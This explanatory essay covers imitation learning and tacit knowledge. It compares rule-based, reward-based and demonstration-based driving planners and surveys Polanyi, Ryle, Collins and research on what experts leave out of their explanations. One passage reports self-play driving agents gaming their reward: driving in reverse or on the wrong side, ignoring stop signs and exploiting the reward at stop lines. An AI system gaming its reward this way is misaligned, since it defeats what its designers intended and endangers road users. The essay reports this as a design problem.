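# Learning from human demonstration when experts cannot state the task

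## Three ways to give a machine a task: rules, rewards and demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone who already does it well. The recordings are called demonstrations, and whoever performs the task is called the expert, even if that is an ordinary driver or another program. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists two other names for the field, learning from demonstration and apprenticeship learning. Much of its appeal is that people can do many things they cannot explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described such knowledge as tacit, and someone who has it can still perform the task for a recording.

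Driving in traffic is a useful example because engineers have given machines this task in three different ways: as a program of rules, as a formula that scores the driving, and as a collection of recorded drives.

- The *state*, sₜ, is the situation at time t: the car's position and speed, the road, the other vehicles.
- The *action*, aₜ, is what the driver does in that state, such as braking or turning the wheel by a certain amount.
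- A *trajectory*, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), is one drive written out as alternating states and actions.
- A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. It is a way of driving, as opposed to a particular drive.
- The *reward*, rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ), is the number that a formula R, the reward function, assigns to an action in a state.
- The *total reward*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, adds up the rewards along a trajectory. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; at γ = 1 they all count equally.

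The definitions follow *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026). Like much of robotics, the textbook uses x and u for state and action, which are written here as s and a. A set of demonstrations is a list of pairs, D = {(sᵢ, aᵢ)}, each containing a state the expert faced and the action the expert took. Rules, rewards and demonstrations all lead to a policy, but they differ in what a person has to supply.

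### One task, three ways

Someone who writes rules supplies the policy itself. This works very well for small jobs. Gammelli and colleagues describe a gate that lifts for a car. It has four states (down, raising, up, lowering), and eight short rules determine what the motor does when a sensor detects a car or the gate reaches its stop. Rules are harder to write when many things matter at once, because the number of states can grow combinatorially. Such a program also has no sensible response to an event its designer did not foresee.

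Driving programs use more flexible rules. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) describe one, PDM-Closed, which chooses a lane to follow and then drafts fifteen candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions across the lane. The candidates come from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. PDM-Closed simulates all fifteen and keeps the one that scores best on traffic rules, progress and comfort. If it predicts a collision within two seconds, it brakes.

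With a reward function, a person writes down what counts as good driving but leaves the method open. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error aimed at a high total reward, then finds a policy. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used a very short reward: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The policy practised in simulation against copies of itself, which is called self-play. A car could earn the full reward while driving in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Designers usually respond by adding terms to the reward, and an earlier system, GIGAFLOW, needed nine that its makers tuned one by one. Written rewards go wrong in other ways too. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which built on GIGAFLOW's ideas, reports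 cars that disregarded stop signs and exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines.

With demonstrations, the program learns from recorded drives, without a person supplying a method or a score. It learns either by predicting the driver's action or by inferring a reward from the driver's behaviour. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, count ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon project, among the first successes of this approach to driving. Its neural network, with five units between a 30-by-32 input image and 30 possible outputs, steered a vehicle across North America.

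Le Large and colleagues report how all three approaches did on one benchmark, nuPlan, which scores a planner from 0 to 100 over 1,118 simulated traffic scenarios. These are the results when the surrounding cars react to the planner:

| What people supplied | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | PDM-Closed | 92.12 |
| A reward function | GIGAFLOW | 93.8 |
| Demonstrations | FlowDrive | 85.37 |
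| Rules and demonstrations | Mosaic | 94.18 |
| A human drive, replayed unchanged | none | 80.32 |

The bottom row shows why a policy needs more than a recording. Replaying the human's path scored 93.53 when the other cars also repeated their recorded movements. When the other cars reacted instead, that path was sometimes wrong, and the replay could not adjust.

The other rows suggest that at least some of driving can be put into rules. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) likewise found that a driving rule more than twenty years old beat every leading learned planner of the day when the planners had to drive and not just forecast. However, the test may favor rules, because the surrounding cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model themselves. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) names this as a possible unfair advantage for planners that share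 the model's assumptions. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) used a different simulation of reactive traffic, the rule-based planners lost points and the learned ones gained. On interPlan, a harder set of unusual and highly interactive scenes, PDM-Closed scored 41.23, FlowDrive scored 36.96, and the two combined scored 54.10. Together, these results suggest that a good part of driving fits into rules and that recorded driving adds something the rules lack.

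### The case for showing

Osa and colleagues give the standard reason for using demonstrations, which is that experts know how to demonstrate a task even if they do not know how to program it. Shao (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, recommends imitation when people can easily show the behaviour but "cannot encode it programmatically". Gammelli and colleagues say more cautiously in their textbook that demonstrating is sometimes easier, more efficient or safer than programming the behaviour, writing a cost function or letting the robot explore.

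Some people cannot program a task because they don't know how to write code, and others because they cannot explain the task. A care worker who has never written code could still explain the job to a programmer. Osa and colleagues have people like this in mind when they discuss robots for elder care and manufacturing. A cyclist, however, could not explain to a programmer how to balance. The obvious solution for the care worker is an interview, and an industry tried this approach in the 1970s and 1980s.

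Its products were expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying if-then rules to the facts of a case. A "knowledge engineer" tried to draw out these rules from a specialist in a field such as chemistry or medical diagnosis. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, described the plan as turning know-how into "say-how", which a programmer could then turn into code. He estimated that after nearly ten years, no more than about ten of these systems were earning money. The plan had seemed reasonable because specialists were confident that they could access the rules in their heads.

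Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, had already named this obstacle the field's "bottleneck problem" in 1977, and it later became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Michie wanted to know how severe it was. Tests at his Edinburgh laboratory suggested that the more complex a skill was, the less of it the expert could put into words, and that the inaccessible part began "surprisingly soon". This was worse than a bottleneck equally narrow for every skill, which would have made the work slow but possible.

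Michie's solution came from watching how specialists train people. A master teaches an apprentice mostly through examples in a careful order, rather than by reciting the rules of the craft. A machine that could learn from examples might therefore remove the need to interview experts for their rules. For a robot cyclist, Michie thought the only usable source of expert decisions was a recording of a person riding. Someone still had to say which measurements mattered, but he found that specialists could do this easily even when they could not state complete rules.

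### What the argument assumes

The case for demonstrations is really four claims:

1. The expert does the task well.
2. The expert cannot state the procedure.
3. The expert cannot state what counts as success.
4. The recording contains what the words leave out.

A task may meet some of these conditions and not others. The expert's skill matters because, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out, ordinary imitation is meant only to match the expert. The machine learns the expert's bad habits along with the good ones. The recording may also be incomplete. Shao studies cases in which the expert acts on information that was never logged.

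Some of the knowledge that experts cannot state can still be put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared experts' own accounts of their tacit knowledge with accounts that language models wrote after processing the experts' decisions. The models' accounts were poor when they were based on very few decisions. With enough decisions, they led to better responses than the experts' accounts did, and they also helped novices. So the decisions contained something that the experts' explanations lacked, which supports learning from behaviour, but the models' accounts expressed at least some of it.

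### Stating the procedure and stating the goal

Of the four claims, the two about what an expert cannot state are the easiest to confuse, but they have different consequences. A person who cannot say *how* to do a task cannot write a program to do it. That alone is no reason to collect demonstrations, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure, rather than a procedure.

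The goal of balancing a pole on a cart can be stated in one sentence: keep the pole up and the cart on its short track. But hardly anyone could write down the right push for every combination of angle and speed. Michie's group worked on this task many years before Gammelli and colleagues set it as a student exercise. In the exercise, the state is four numbers (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast it is turning), the action is a push to the left or right, and the machine learns by trial and error. Go and Atari games also have clear goals, and the rules of Go determine who won even though a strong player may be unable to explain a move.

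A writer cannot give the procedure for writing a gripping short story, and a reader who can recognize one would struggle to write a test for it. Without such a test, a machine learning by trial and error has no reliable measure of success.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of such a judgement is not covered by written criteria. They gathered 317 million judgements that people had already made about 2.8 million texts, including code that maintainers merged, papers that conferences accepted and jokes that readers voted up. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared three kinds of model. The first used only checks that a program can run. The second added rubrics, which are written criteria that a language model applied to the text. The third also learned directly from the texts and the judgements,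 so nobody had to name what it learned.

In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the programs and written criteria together accounted for at least 85 per cent of the preference. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they accounted for between 61 and 85 per cent. Spangher and colleagues do not call the remainder tacit knowledge, because they have ruled out competing explanations but have not shown directly what it is. Still, the result supports the claim that success itself can be hard to state. Roughly, most of what people reward can be written down, even in fiction, but a sizeable part apparently cannot.

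Driving falls somewhere between the pole and the story. The goal "arrive without crashing" is easy to write, but it is harder to specify when to let another car go first or how small a gap is rude. Osa and colleagues list driving and tying knots among the tasks whose reward is hard to define by hand. GIGAFLOW's nine reward terms suggest that defining a reward for driving is hard but possible. In practice, a task that experts "cannot state" is often one they could state after months of tuning.

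### Danger and delay

Two other reasons for using demonstrations apply even when experts can state the task. Trial and error can be dangerous because the learner has to make mistakes. Shao's examples of settings where mistakes do too much harm include medical treatment, lending and driving on real roads. Trial and error can also be slow. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis put the practice it needs at thousands or millions of steps, whereas a learner that imitates is given the right answers from the start.

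Demonstrations can speed up learning even when the goal is easy to state. Go has a clear score, yet AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master, began by learning from human games. Osa and colleagues explain that in such cases the expert helps narrow an enormous search, and they cite a theoretical result that this can exponentially reduce the amount of practice needed. But the human games were a shortcut, since later programs reached superhuman play in Go and chess without them.

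These reasons have different remedies. A good simulator makes trial and error safe and cheap, and Gammelli and colleagues advise that reinforcement learning may then be the better choice, but a simulator can't supply a goal that nobody has written down.

The driving experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues nearly isolates this. Their cars practised in simulation, with nobody at risk, for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. A full training run took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card. Some policies learned from the reward alone. For others, the researchers first trained a small network to copy 30 minutes of human driving, then penalised the policy for acting differently from that network.

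Both kinds of policy drove well among copies of themselves, with collision rates of 1.0 per cent for the reward alone and 0.2 per cent with the human data added. In a harder test, they drove among vehicles that followed paths recorded from real traffic. Both still reached the destination without crashing or leaving the road in about 97 per cent of scenarios, but adding the half hour of human driving cut collisions that were the car's own fault from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. However, departures from the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, and recorded vehicles are an imperfect stand-in for people because they cannot react. Both kinds of policy already had plenty of safe practice, so the drop in collisions cannot be explained by the human data replacing dangerous or slow practice. More likely, the human data contained driving habits that the reward had left out.

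## What tacit knowledge is, and why some of it resists words

Drivers seldom notice such habits and would struggle to list them. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, thought all human knowledge rests on things people know but cannot say. Early in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he writes that "we can know more than we can tell", which has become the usual short definition of tacit knowledge. But people fail to tell what they know for different reasons. Nobody may have asked them, they may lack words that an observer could supply, or the knowledge may be impossible for anyone to put into words. The case for recording experts depends on which reason applies.

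### From the details to the whole

Polanyi begins with the example of recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers, yet cannot say which features they go by. Polanyi argues that part of this knowledge stays unspoken even when people have a way to communicate a face. British police kept a file of facial features, 550 of them according to *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), an earlier article that makes much of the same argument. A witness could build a likeness by choosing eyes, lips and a chin, but she still had to match each chin against a remembered one, and could not say how she did that.

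The argument then goes in four steps:

1. Recognising a face involves many details and one whole, the face. Riding a bicycle likewise involves many small muscular movements and one performance.
2. People attend to the whole and merely rely on the details. In Polanyi's terms, they attend *from* the details (the "proximal" term) *to* the whole (the "distal" term).
3. Someone who relies on a detail knows it by what it contributes. A cyclist can tell that her movements were right because the bicycle stayed up.
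4. If she turns her attention to the movements themselves, they stop contributing and the performance falls apart.

So while she is riding, she cannot observe the details that a description would have to list. These details need not be parts of the whole. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, an article from the same year as the book, Polanyi points out that most of the clues people use to see an object are separate from it.

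Some of Polanyi's evidence comes from everyday experience. Anyone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound will find that the meaning fades. He also cites a 1949 experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon expected a shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which syllables preceded the shocks. Polanyi admits that such studies cover only a narrow range of cases.

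All this explains why performers describe their own skills poorly, but it does not show that nobody could describe those skills. Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of a cyclist's muscular acts, and that this may help in training. But he argues that a learner who has practised every fragment still has to find the knack of combining them. Teaching by example leaves similar work to the learner, since a teacher who explains a word by pointing at things depends on the pupil to see what those things have in common. Recorded demonstrations are also examples, so on this account they can convey more of a skill than words can, but only to a learner that can find the pattern in them.

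Recognition may not always work as Polanyi thought. Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, points out that someone who recognises a colour may not be relying on any further details. And a person who knows her own raincoat by the way the sleeve meets the shoulder may be attending to exactly that, and lack only a tailor's vocabulary. Thornton also discusses chick-sexers, who sort day-old chicks by sex and are often cited as people who cannot explain their skill. After four to six weeks of training, they can sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95 per cent accuracy. But many of them learned with diagrams that they later stopped needing, so the skill could always be explained at least in part.

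### Knowing how and knowing that

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had earlier, in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), distinguished knowing *that* something is true, such as that a bicycle has two wheels, from knowing *how* to do something, such as ride one. He argued against the "intellectualist" view that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers a relevant truth or rule and then acts on it.

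Ryle objects that if every intelligent act had to follow an act of considering a rule, there would be an infinite regress. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, so it would need an earlier act of considering, which would need another, and nobody could ever begin.

Applying a rule raises the same problem. Ryle imagines a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and maxim he can think of. The weak player memorizes them all and still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would also have to know when to use that one. At some point, knowing how to apply rules must involve something other than knowing another rule.

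Ryle concluded that experts in such skills "can only show what they know", but he also held that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person succeeds. Cookery books do something like this, though reading one does not make anyone a cook. Unlike the reader of a cookery book, a computer's processor can carry out each instruction without having to understand it, so the regress does not rule out programming a skill, although the program must still recognise which situation it is in.

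Ryle did not think showing was enough either. He thought people acquire skills by doing exercises that a teacher corrects, and that they learn to judge their own mistakes. He contrasted such learners with a circus seal that has learned a routine. A program trained only on recordings gets examples of the skill, but no one corrects its attempts.

### Balancing a bicycle and riding it in traffic

The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, classified tacit knowledge by what keeps people from explaining it. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. Riding a bicycle can involve all three.

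*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could put into words but has not. For example, a cyclist might lend out her bicycle and forget to mention that the back brake is weak. She could explain this in one sentence, which would be more direct than a recording of her riding. But telling works only if somebody knows what to tell. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes scientists who tried to build a new kind of gas laser from circuit diagrams. They put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential in a high-voltage pulsed device. Builders could copy this setup without understanding the reason for it, which became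 common knowledge only later.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body's skill, and balancing a bicycle is the standard example. The physics of it is no secret. In a steady turn, a bicycle moving at speed v and leaning at an angle θ stays in balance if it follows a curve of radius

r = v² / (g tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Polanyi gave a version of this rule in 1958. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius has to be about 29 metres. At half the speed it has to be about 7. No rider works this out. Collins's explanation, as Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reports it, is that people cannot calculate fast enough to use the rules. A computer can, so an engineer might program a robot to balance without recording anybody. A recording could still help, since it shows how a rider copes with bumps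 and gusts of wind that the simple formula leaves out.

Riding in traffic also takes *collective* tacit knowledge, which belongs to a community and its changing practice. The cyclist has to know how far into the lane she may ride, whether a driver's glance means she can go, and when insisting on her right of way is rude. She learns this by living among people who observe the same customs. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of theories of tacit knowledge, summarises Collins's view of whether such knowledge can become explicit as "not in the foreseeable future".

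Recordings can capture some of these customs, but only as they were at one place and time. Unlike balance, which depends on gravity and so stays the same, customs change. In January 2022, Britain's Highway Code was changed to say that drivers and cyclists turning at a junction should give way to people waiting to cross. A program trained on footage from 2021 would have learned the earlier custom.

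### Facts, hidden rules and "like this"

Not everyone accepts that knowing how is a separate kind of knowledge. Snowdon raised doubts about the distinction in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, and the best-known attack on it is *Knowing How* (2001) by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson. On their account, a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact about some way of riding, namely that it is a way for her to ride. They add that she must think of it in a practical manner, which is meant to distinguish her from someone who has only watched others cycle. They reply to the regress argument that people act on facts without first considering them, as when someone turns a doorknob knowing that this opens the door but without stopping to think about it.

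Ryle's defenders are unpersuaded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that an intellectualist who appeals to mental states of this kind assumes what Ryle disputes. Bäckström and Gustafsson argue that the regress applies more broadly than Stanley seems to recognise. The theory also depends heavily on the "practical manner" of thinking, which is hard to explain without appealing again to the ability to ride. But the dispute matters less for learning from demonstrations than one might expect. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, what the cyclist knows has the form "*this* is a way to ride", and she may be able to show what "this" refers to without being able to describe it.

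Jerry Fodor's theory is a greater threat to the premise. In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), he considers people who can tie their shoes but cannot explain how. He argues that if the best simulation of what they do is a machine that follows a certain sequence of instructions, then they know those instructions tacitly. He avoids Ryle's regress by ending the sequence in elementary operations that the nervous system performs without further instructions. If he is right, experts cannot state the rules they follow only because they fail to observe them in themselves, and a scientist could infer those rules from demonstrations and write them down.

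Ryle had dismissed talk of "implicit" rules as a "shuffle", because a fool could possess the rules and still misuse them. Fodor's elementary operations are an answer to that objection. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Fodor later acknowledged that he was "in trouble" if mechanisms were the wrong sort of answer to Ryle's questions.

A more practical difficulty is that different rules can produce the same behaviour. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add two and continues the series correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The pupil believes he is going on in the same way, and everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both his rule and the teacher's. Similarly, many policies can agree on every pair in a finite set of demonstrations, D, but differ in states the expert never met.

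Collins also disagrees with Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton about Wittgenstein's pupil. In 1985 Collins argued from this example that no explanation fully states how to go on, and that a shared social life fills the gap. Thornton replies that people who share a practice have no gap to fill, because they simply see which way a signpost points. He and Gascoigne develop this view in *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), where they treat tacit knowledge as practical knowledge that a person can articulate, but only in context and by showing. For example, a cook who stirs a batter and says it should look "like this" has expressed what she knows, but only to someone who can see the batter.

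On this view a demonstration is itself a form of articulation, and experts cannot state the task only in the sense that they cannot put it into words that make sense outside the situation. This helps explain how a demonstration can carry knowledge, but the learner needs what Thornton calls "eyes to see". A human apprentice shares enough background with the cook to know that she means the thickness of the batter, not the colour of the bowl, but a program may not. The theory's weakness is that it gives no test for whether a learner has this ability, other than waiting to see if it learns.

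Tsoukas, who writes about management, rejects the popular idea that firms can "convert" tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, but he thinks people can still discuss their skilled performances.

### Polanyi's paradox

The economist David Autor applied Polanyi's remark to jobs. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he argued that programmers can automate a task with conventional programming only if they can write out its steps. Tasks that people do without knowing the steps are therefore hard to automate, even when they seem easy. Autor called this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox", and it helped him explain why computers had taken over much more bookkeeping than cleaning.

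Autor named two ways around this problem. One is to change the environment so that the task no longer requires tacit knowledge, as warehouses do when they arrange their floors and shelves to suit robots. He put Google's self-driving cars of the time in this group because they depended on detailed maps that people had prepared in advance. The other is to let a program learn from examples, as Michie had proposed. Autor reported that researchers disagreed about whether such programs would ever handle exceptional cases well.

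Changing the bicycle or the road can reduce the skill a cyclist needs. A third wheel removes the need to balance, and a separate cycle path removes most of the need to negotiate with drivers, but only as far as the next junction. Learning from examples could handle both balance and traffic, provided that someone keeps the traffic examples up to date.

Autor's pair leaves out trial and error towards a goal that someone can state, as in Go. Polanyi believed that nobody could search for a discovery without a tacit sense of what they were looking for. The computer scientist Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that a searcher needs only a way to generate candidate solutions and a way to recognise a correct one. Chuma and colleagues think that the systems from AlphaGo to AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems, support Simon's view. But they think he was wrong to expect that people could state the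 rules of thumb that guide a search, because learned networks guide the strongest systems and nobody can put that guidance into words. Their paper also promotes a memory design with a commercial version, but this observation does not depend on the design.

### Do trained networks hold tacit knowledge?

If nobody can state what guides such a network, the network itself may seem to have tacit knowledge. Three recent papers on large language models, which learn by predicting text, treat this idea very differently.

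Cheng argues by contradiction that no set of human-readable rules can completely describe what a language model does. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, but expert systems were far weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of these models are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

The weak step in the argument is treating any readable set of rules as an expert system of the kind that failed. The failures of the 1980s involved the rules engineers managed to write then, and they don't show that nobody could write better ones. Even a sound version of the argument would establish only that some of a model's ability cannot be written as rules. The results of Spangher and colleagues suggest that some of the valuable part can be.

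Cheng's second argument draws on Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese parable. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the previous cut. Cheng argues that quantities that continuously affect one another do not fit into separate if-then rules, however many someone writes. This is a fair point about lists of rules, but a formula can relate continuous quantities, as the bicycle formula does in one line.

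Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses a definition from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 looked for something between a rule that a programmer has stored in a machine and behaviour that merely happens to fit a rule. Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs mean something.
- *Causal systematicity*: one internal mechanism handles all the inputs that turn on the same fact.
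- *Syntactic structure*: those inputs share a property that brings the mechanism into play.

Davies thought that neural networks failed the condition of syntactic structure, because a network represents "coffee" differently in "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee". Budding relaxes the condition to accept representations that are close together instead of identical, which language models have.

She cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) as evidence of causal systematicity. They altered the weights of a language model, GPT-J, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave answers consistent with the change when they reworded the question, while its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the edit would have affected only one of them. Experiments like this also help somewhat with the problem of Wittgenstein's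 pupil, because intervening inside a system can distinguish between rules that fit its past behaviour equally well.

The evidence has gaps, several of which Budding points out herself. The edits did not always generalise. Another group found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not locate where the model stores a fact. GPT-J is also an early model, and a defender of Davies could reject the relaxed condition. A more basic problem for anyone interested in demonstrations is that "tacit" in this debate means that an engineer cannot simply read the rule off the machine. The location of the Eiffel Tower is easy to put into words, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a network can hold what a cyclist knows. According to Cursor's *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?* (2025), Budding concedes that tacit knowledge in her sense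 is a limited form of knowledge.

Collins and Thorne argue that the important knowledge is held by communities, and that language models have no access to much of it. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The physicists decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and they thought the paper read like the work of a crank. Scientists learn to make such judgements during their apprenticeship, largely by talking in small groups, and most of that talk never gets into the text that models learn from.

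Collins and Thorne also experimented with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, which hide a car and two goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. In April 2025, all 20 models they asked recommended switching, and none considered that the goat might be the better prize, whereas all ten people whose answers they counted did.

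The comparison between people and models has weaknesses. The researchers discarded four of the 14 human replies, including two that gave no reason and may have missed the catch. The puzzle also tests common sense rather than the knowledge of a specialist community. Finally, the researchers predict that models will soon solve the puzzle because people will have written about it, so a later success would not count against their argument.

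Later evidence counts against Collins and Thorne's broader claim that models fail as soon as a question is new. Chuma and colleagues report that in July 2026 someone used the Fable model to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. There was no published solution for the model to learn from. Collins and Thorne do expect machines to contribute in fields where everyone agrees on the rules, and mathematics may be such a field.

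Their point about access is stronger, because a program cannot learn from conversations that nobody recorded. They can imagine a model that understands speech listening to a group of physicists, as Collins did. But they expect that it would lack the general training in physics that the physicists had received before joining the group, which Collins still lacked after 45 years.

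## Why experts leave things out when they explain

Experts leave a lot out of their explanations, even when they are willing to talk and someone is recording them. Psychologists usually attribute this to practice, which changes how people do a task. A learner driver changes gear by following instructions: foot off the accelerator, clutch down, move the lever, clutch up. A few years later she does it while chatting to a passenger, and may have to mime the movements to say what comes first.

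### How practice removes the steps

In the 1960s the psychologist Paul Fitts divided the learning of a skill into three stages. In the cognitive stage, the learner works out what to do, often by talking herself through it. In the associative stage, she links the steps and makes fewer mistakes. By the autonomous stage, the skill needs so little attention that she can do something else at the same time.

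John Anderson proposed a mechanism for this in 1982. He suggested that people first store instructions as facts ("declarative" knowledge), which they have to look up and interpret one at a time. Practice merges steps that always follow one another and builds the facts into the resulting procedure, so people no longer have to look them up. The result is "procedural" knowledge, a direct link from a situation to a response. The original facts may survive in memory, but the person no longer uses them and can forget them without performing any worse.

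Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can directly report only what passes through short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at a time. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head can report that she reached 315 on the way to 765, but someone who adds 3 and 4 has no intermediate steps to report. With practice, more and more of a skill becomes like the addition. The steps typically run about ten times faster, and their results no longer enter short-term memory, so the expert can't report them directly.

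One experiment they review shows this. Dean and Martin (1966) had people learn pairs of items in an order that let them use an earlier item as a stepping stone to a later one. Most people said they had used these stepping stones, but a group that practised the final list for ten extra rounds reported using them significantly less often.

Practice cannot fully explain these omissions. Recognising a familiar pattern can take as little as a twentieth of a second, and Ericsson and Simon think the intermediate stages never enter short-term memory. Someone who can't explain how they recognise a face may therefore never have been aware of the steps, rather than having forgotten them.

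### Explaining a choice and thinking aloud

People often give a fluent account of how they did something even when the steps are missing from memory. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that such accounts are often based on theories about what would plausibly cause the behaviour, rather than on any memory of what did.

In one study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

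They also cite an earlier experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, whose subjects had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to swing one cord like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said the hint had helped. Some people had also seen a useless hint beforehand, and all of them credited that one instead.

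The best evidence that people were theorising comes from a study in which 152 people read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them in a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and those who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so readers could give this answer without remembering their own reaction.

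Ericsson and Simon replied that these experiments asked for information that people had never had in memory. The preference for the right-hand side showed up only across many shoppers, so no single shopper could observe it. Other questions came too long after the event, or supplied so much background that people could answer without trying to remember anything. Ericsson and Simon recommended having people say what they are thinking while they do the task. This may slow them slightly but should not otherwise change how they do it. Asking for explanations can change how people do the task, because it makes them attend to things they would otherwise ignore.

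Ericsson and Simon had good evidence that people's reports while thinking aloud can be accurate. In a card-sorting experiment, people stated the rule they were following before they placed each card. A reanalysis found that they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But these people were consciously following simple rules, which an expert may no longer do. Even an accurate report can be incomplete, and Ericsson and Simon accept that people thinking aloud will leave out automatic steps.

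More recent research also suggests that Nisbett and Wilson were too pessimistic about some choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine listed features, then to say how much each feature had mattered. The average correlation between these stated weights and weights estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who saw all their choices, which suggests that they were not merely inferring their preferences from their behaviour. But the researchers had named the features for them, and comparing homes from a list is deliberate.

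These studies suggest that experts' reports of what they noticed deserve more trust than their theories of why they acted. The studies don't measure how much an expert leaves out, because their subjects were shoppers and students rather than experts at a task.

### What surgeons leave out

Surgical educators have tried to count the omissions. Their main tool is *cognitive task analysis*, a family of methods for getting experts to describe the steps, cues and decisions in their work. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) puts the number of methods at more than a hundred. They include thinking aloud and the critical decision method, in which an interviewer asks an expert to recall an unusual incident and then probes what she noticed and decided at each point. Asking "How did you know to stop there?" gives the expert something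 more specific to remember than asking how she does her job.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons with reputations as outstanding teachers while they taught colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers told the surgeons to think out loud and to describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible for trainees who were only watching. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory, and an investigator who had reviewed the films asked them probing questions.

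From the interviews, the researchers drew up a checklist of 26 steps and a list of decision points (the paper gives their number as both 14 and 16). They then checked how much of this each surgeon had said on film:

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained ("how to") | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The gap between the first two columns matters to a learner because an instruction like "Get past the bend in the bowel" mentions a step without helping anyone do it.

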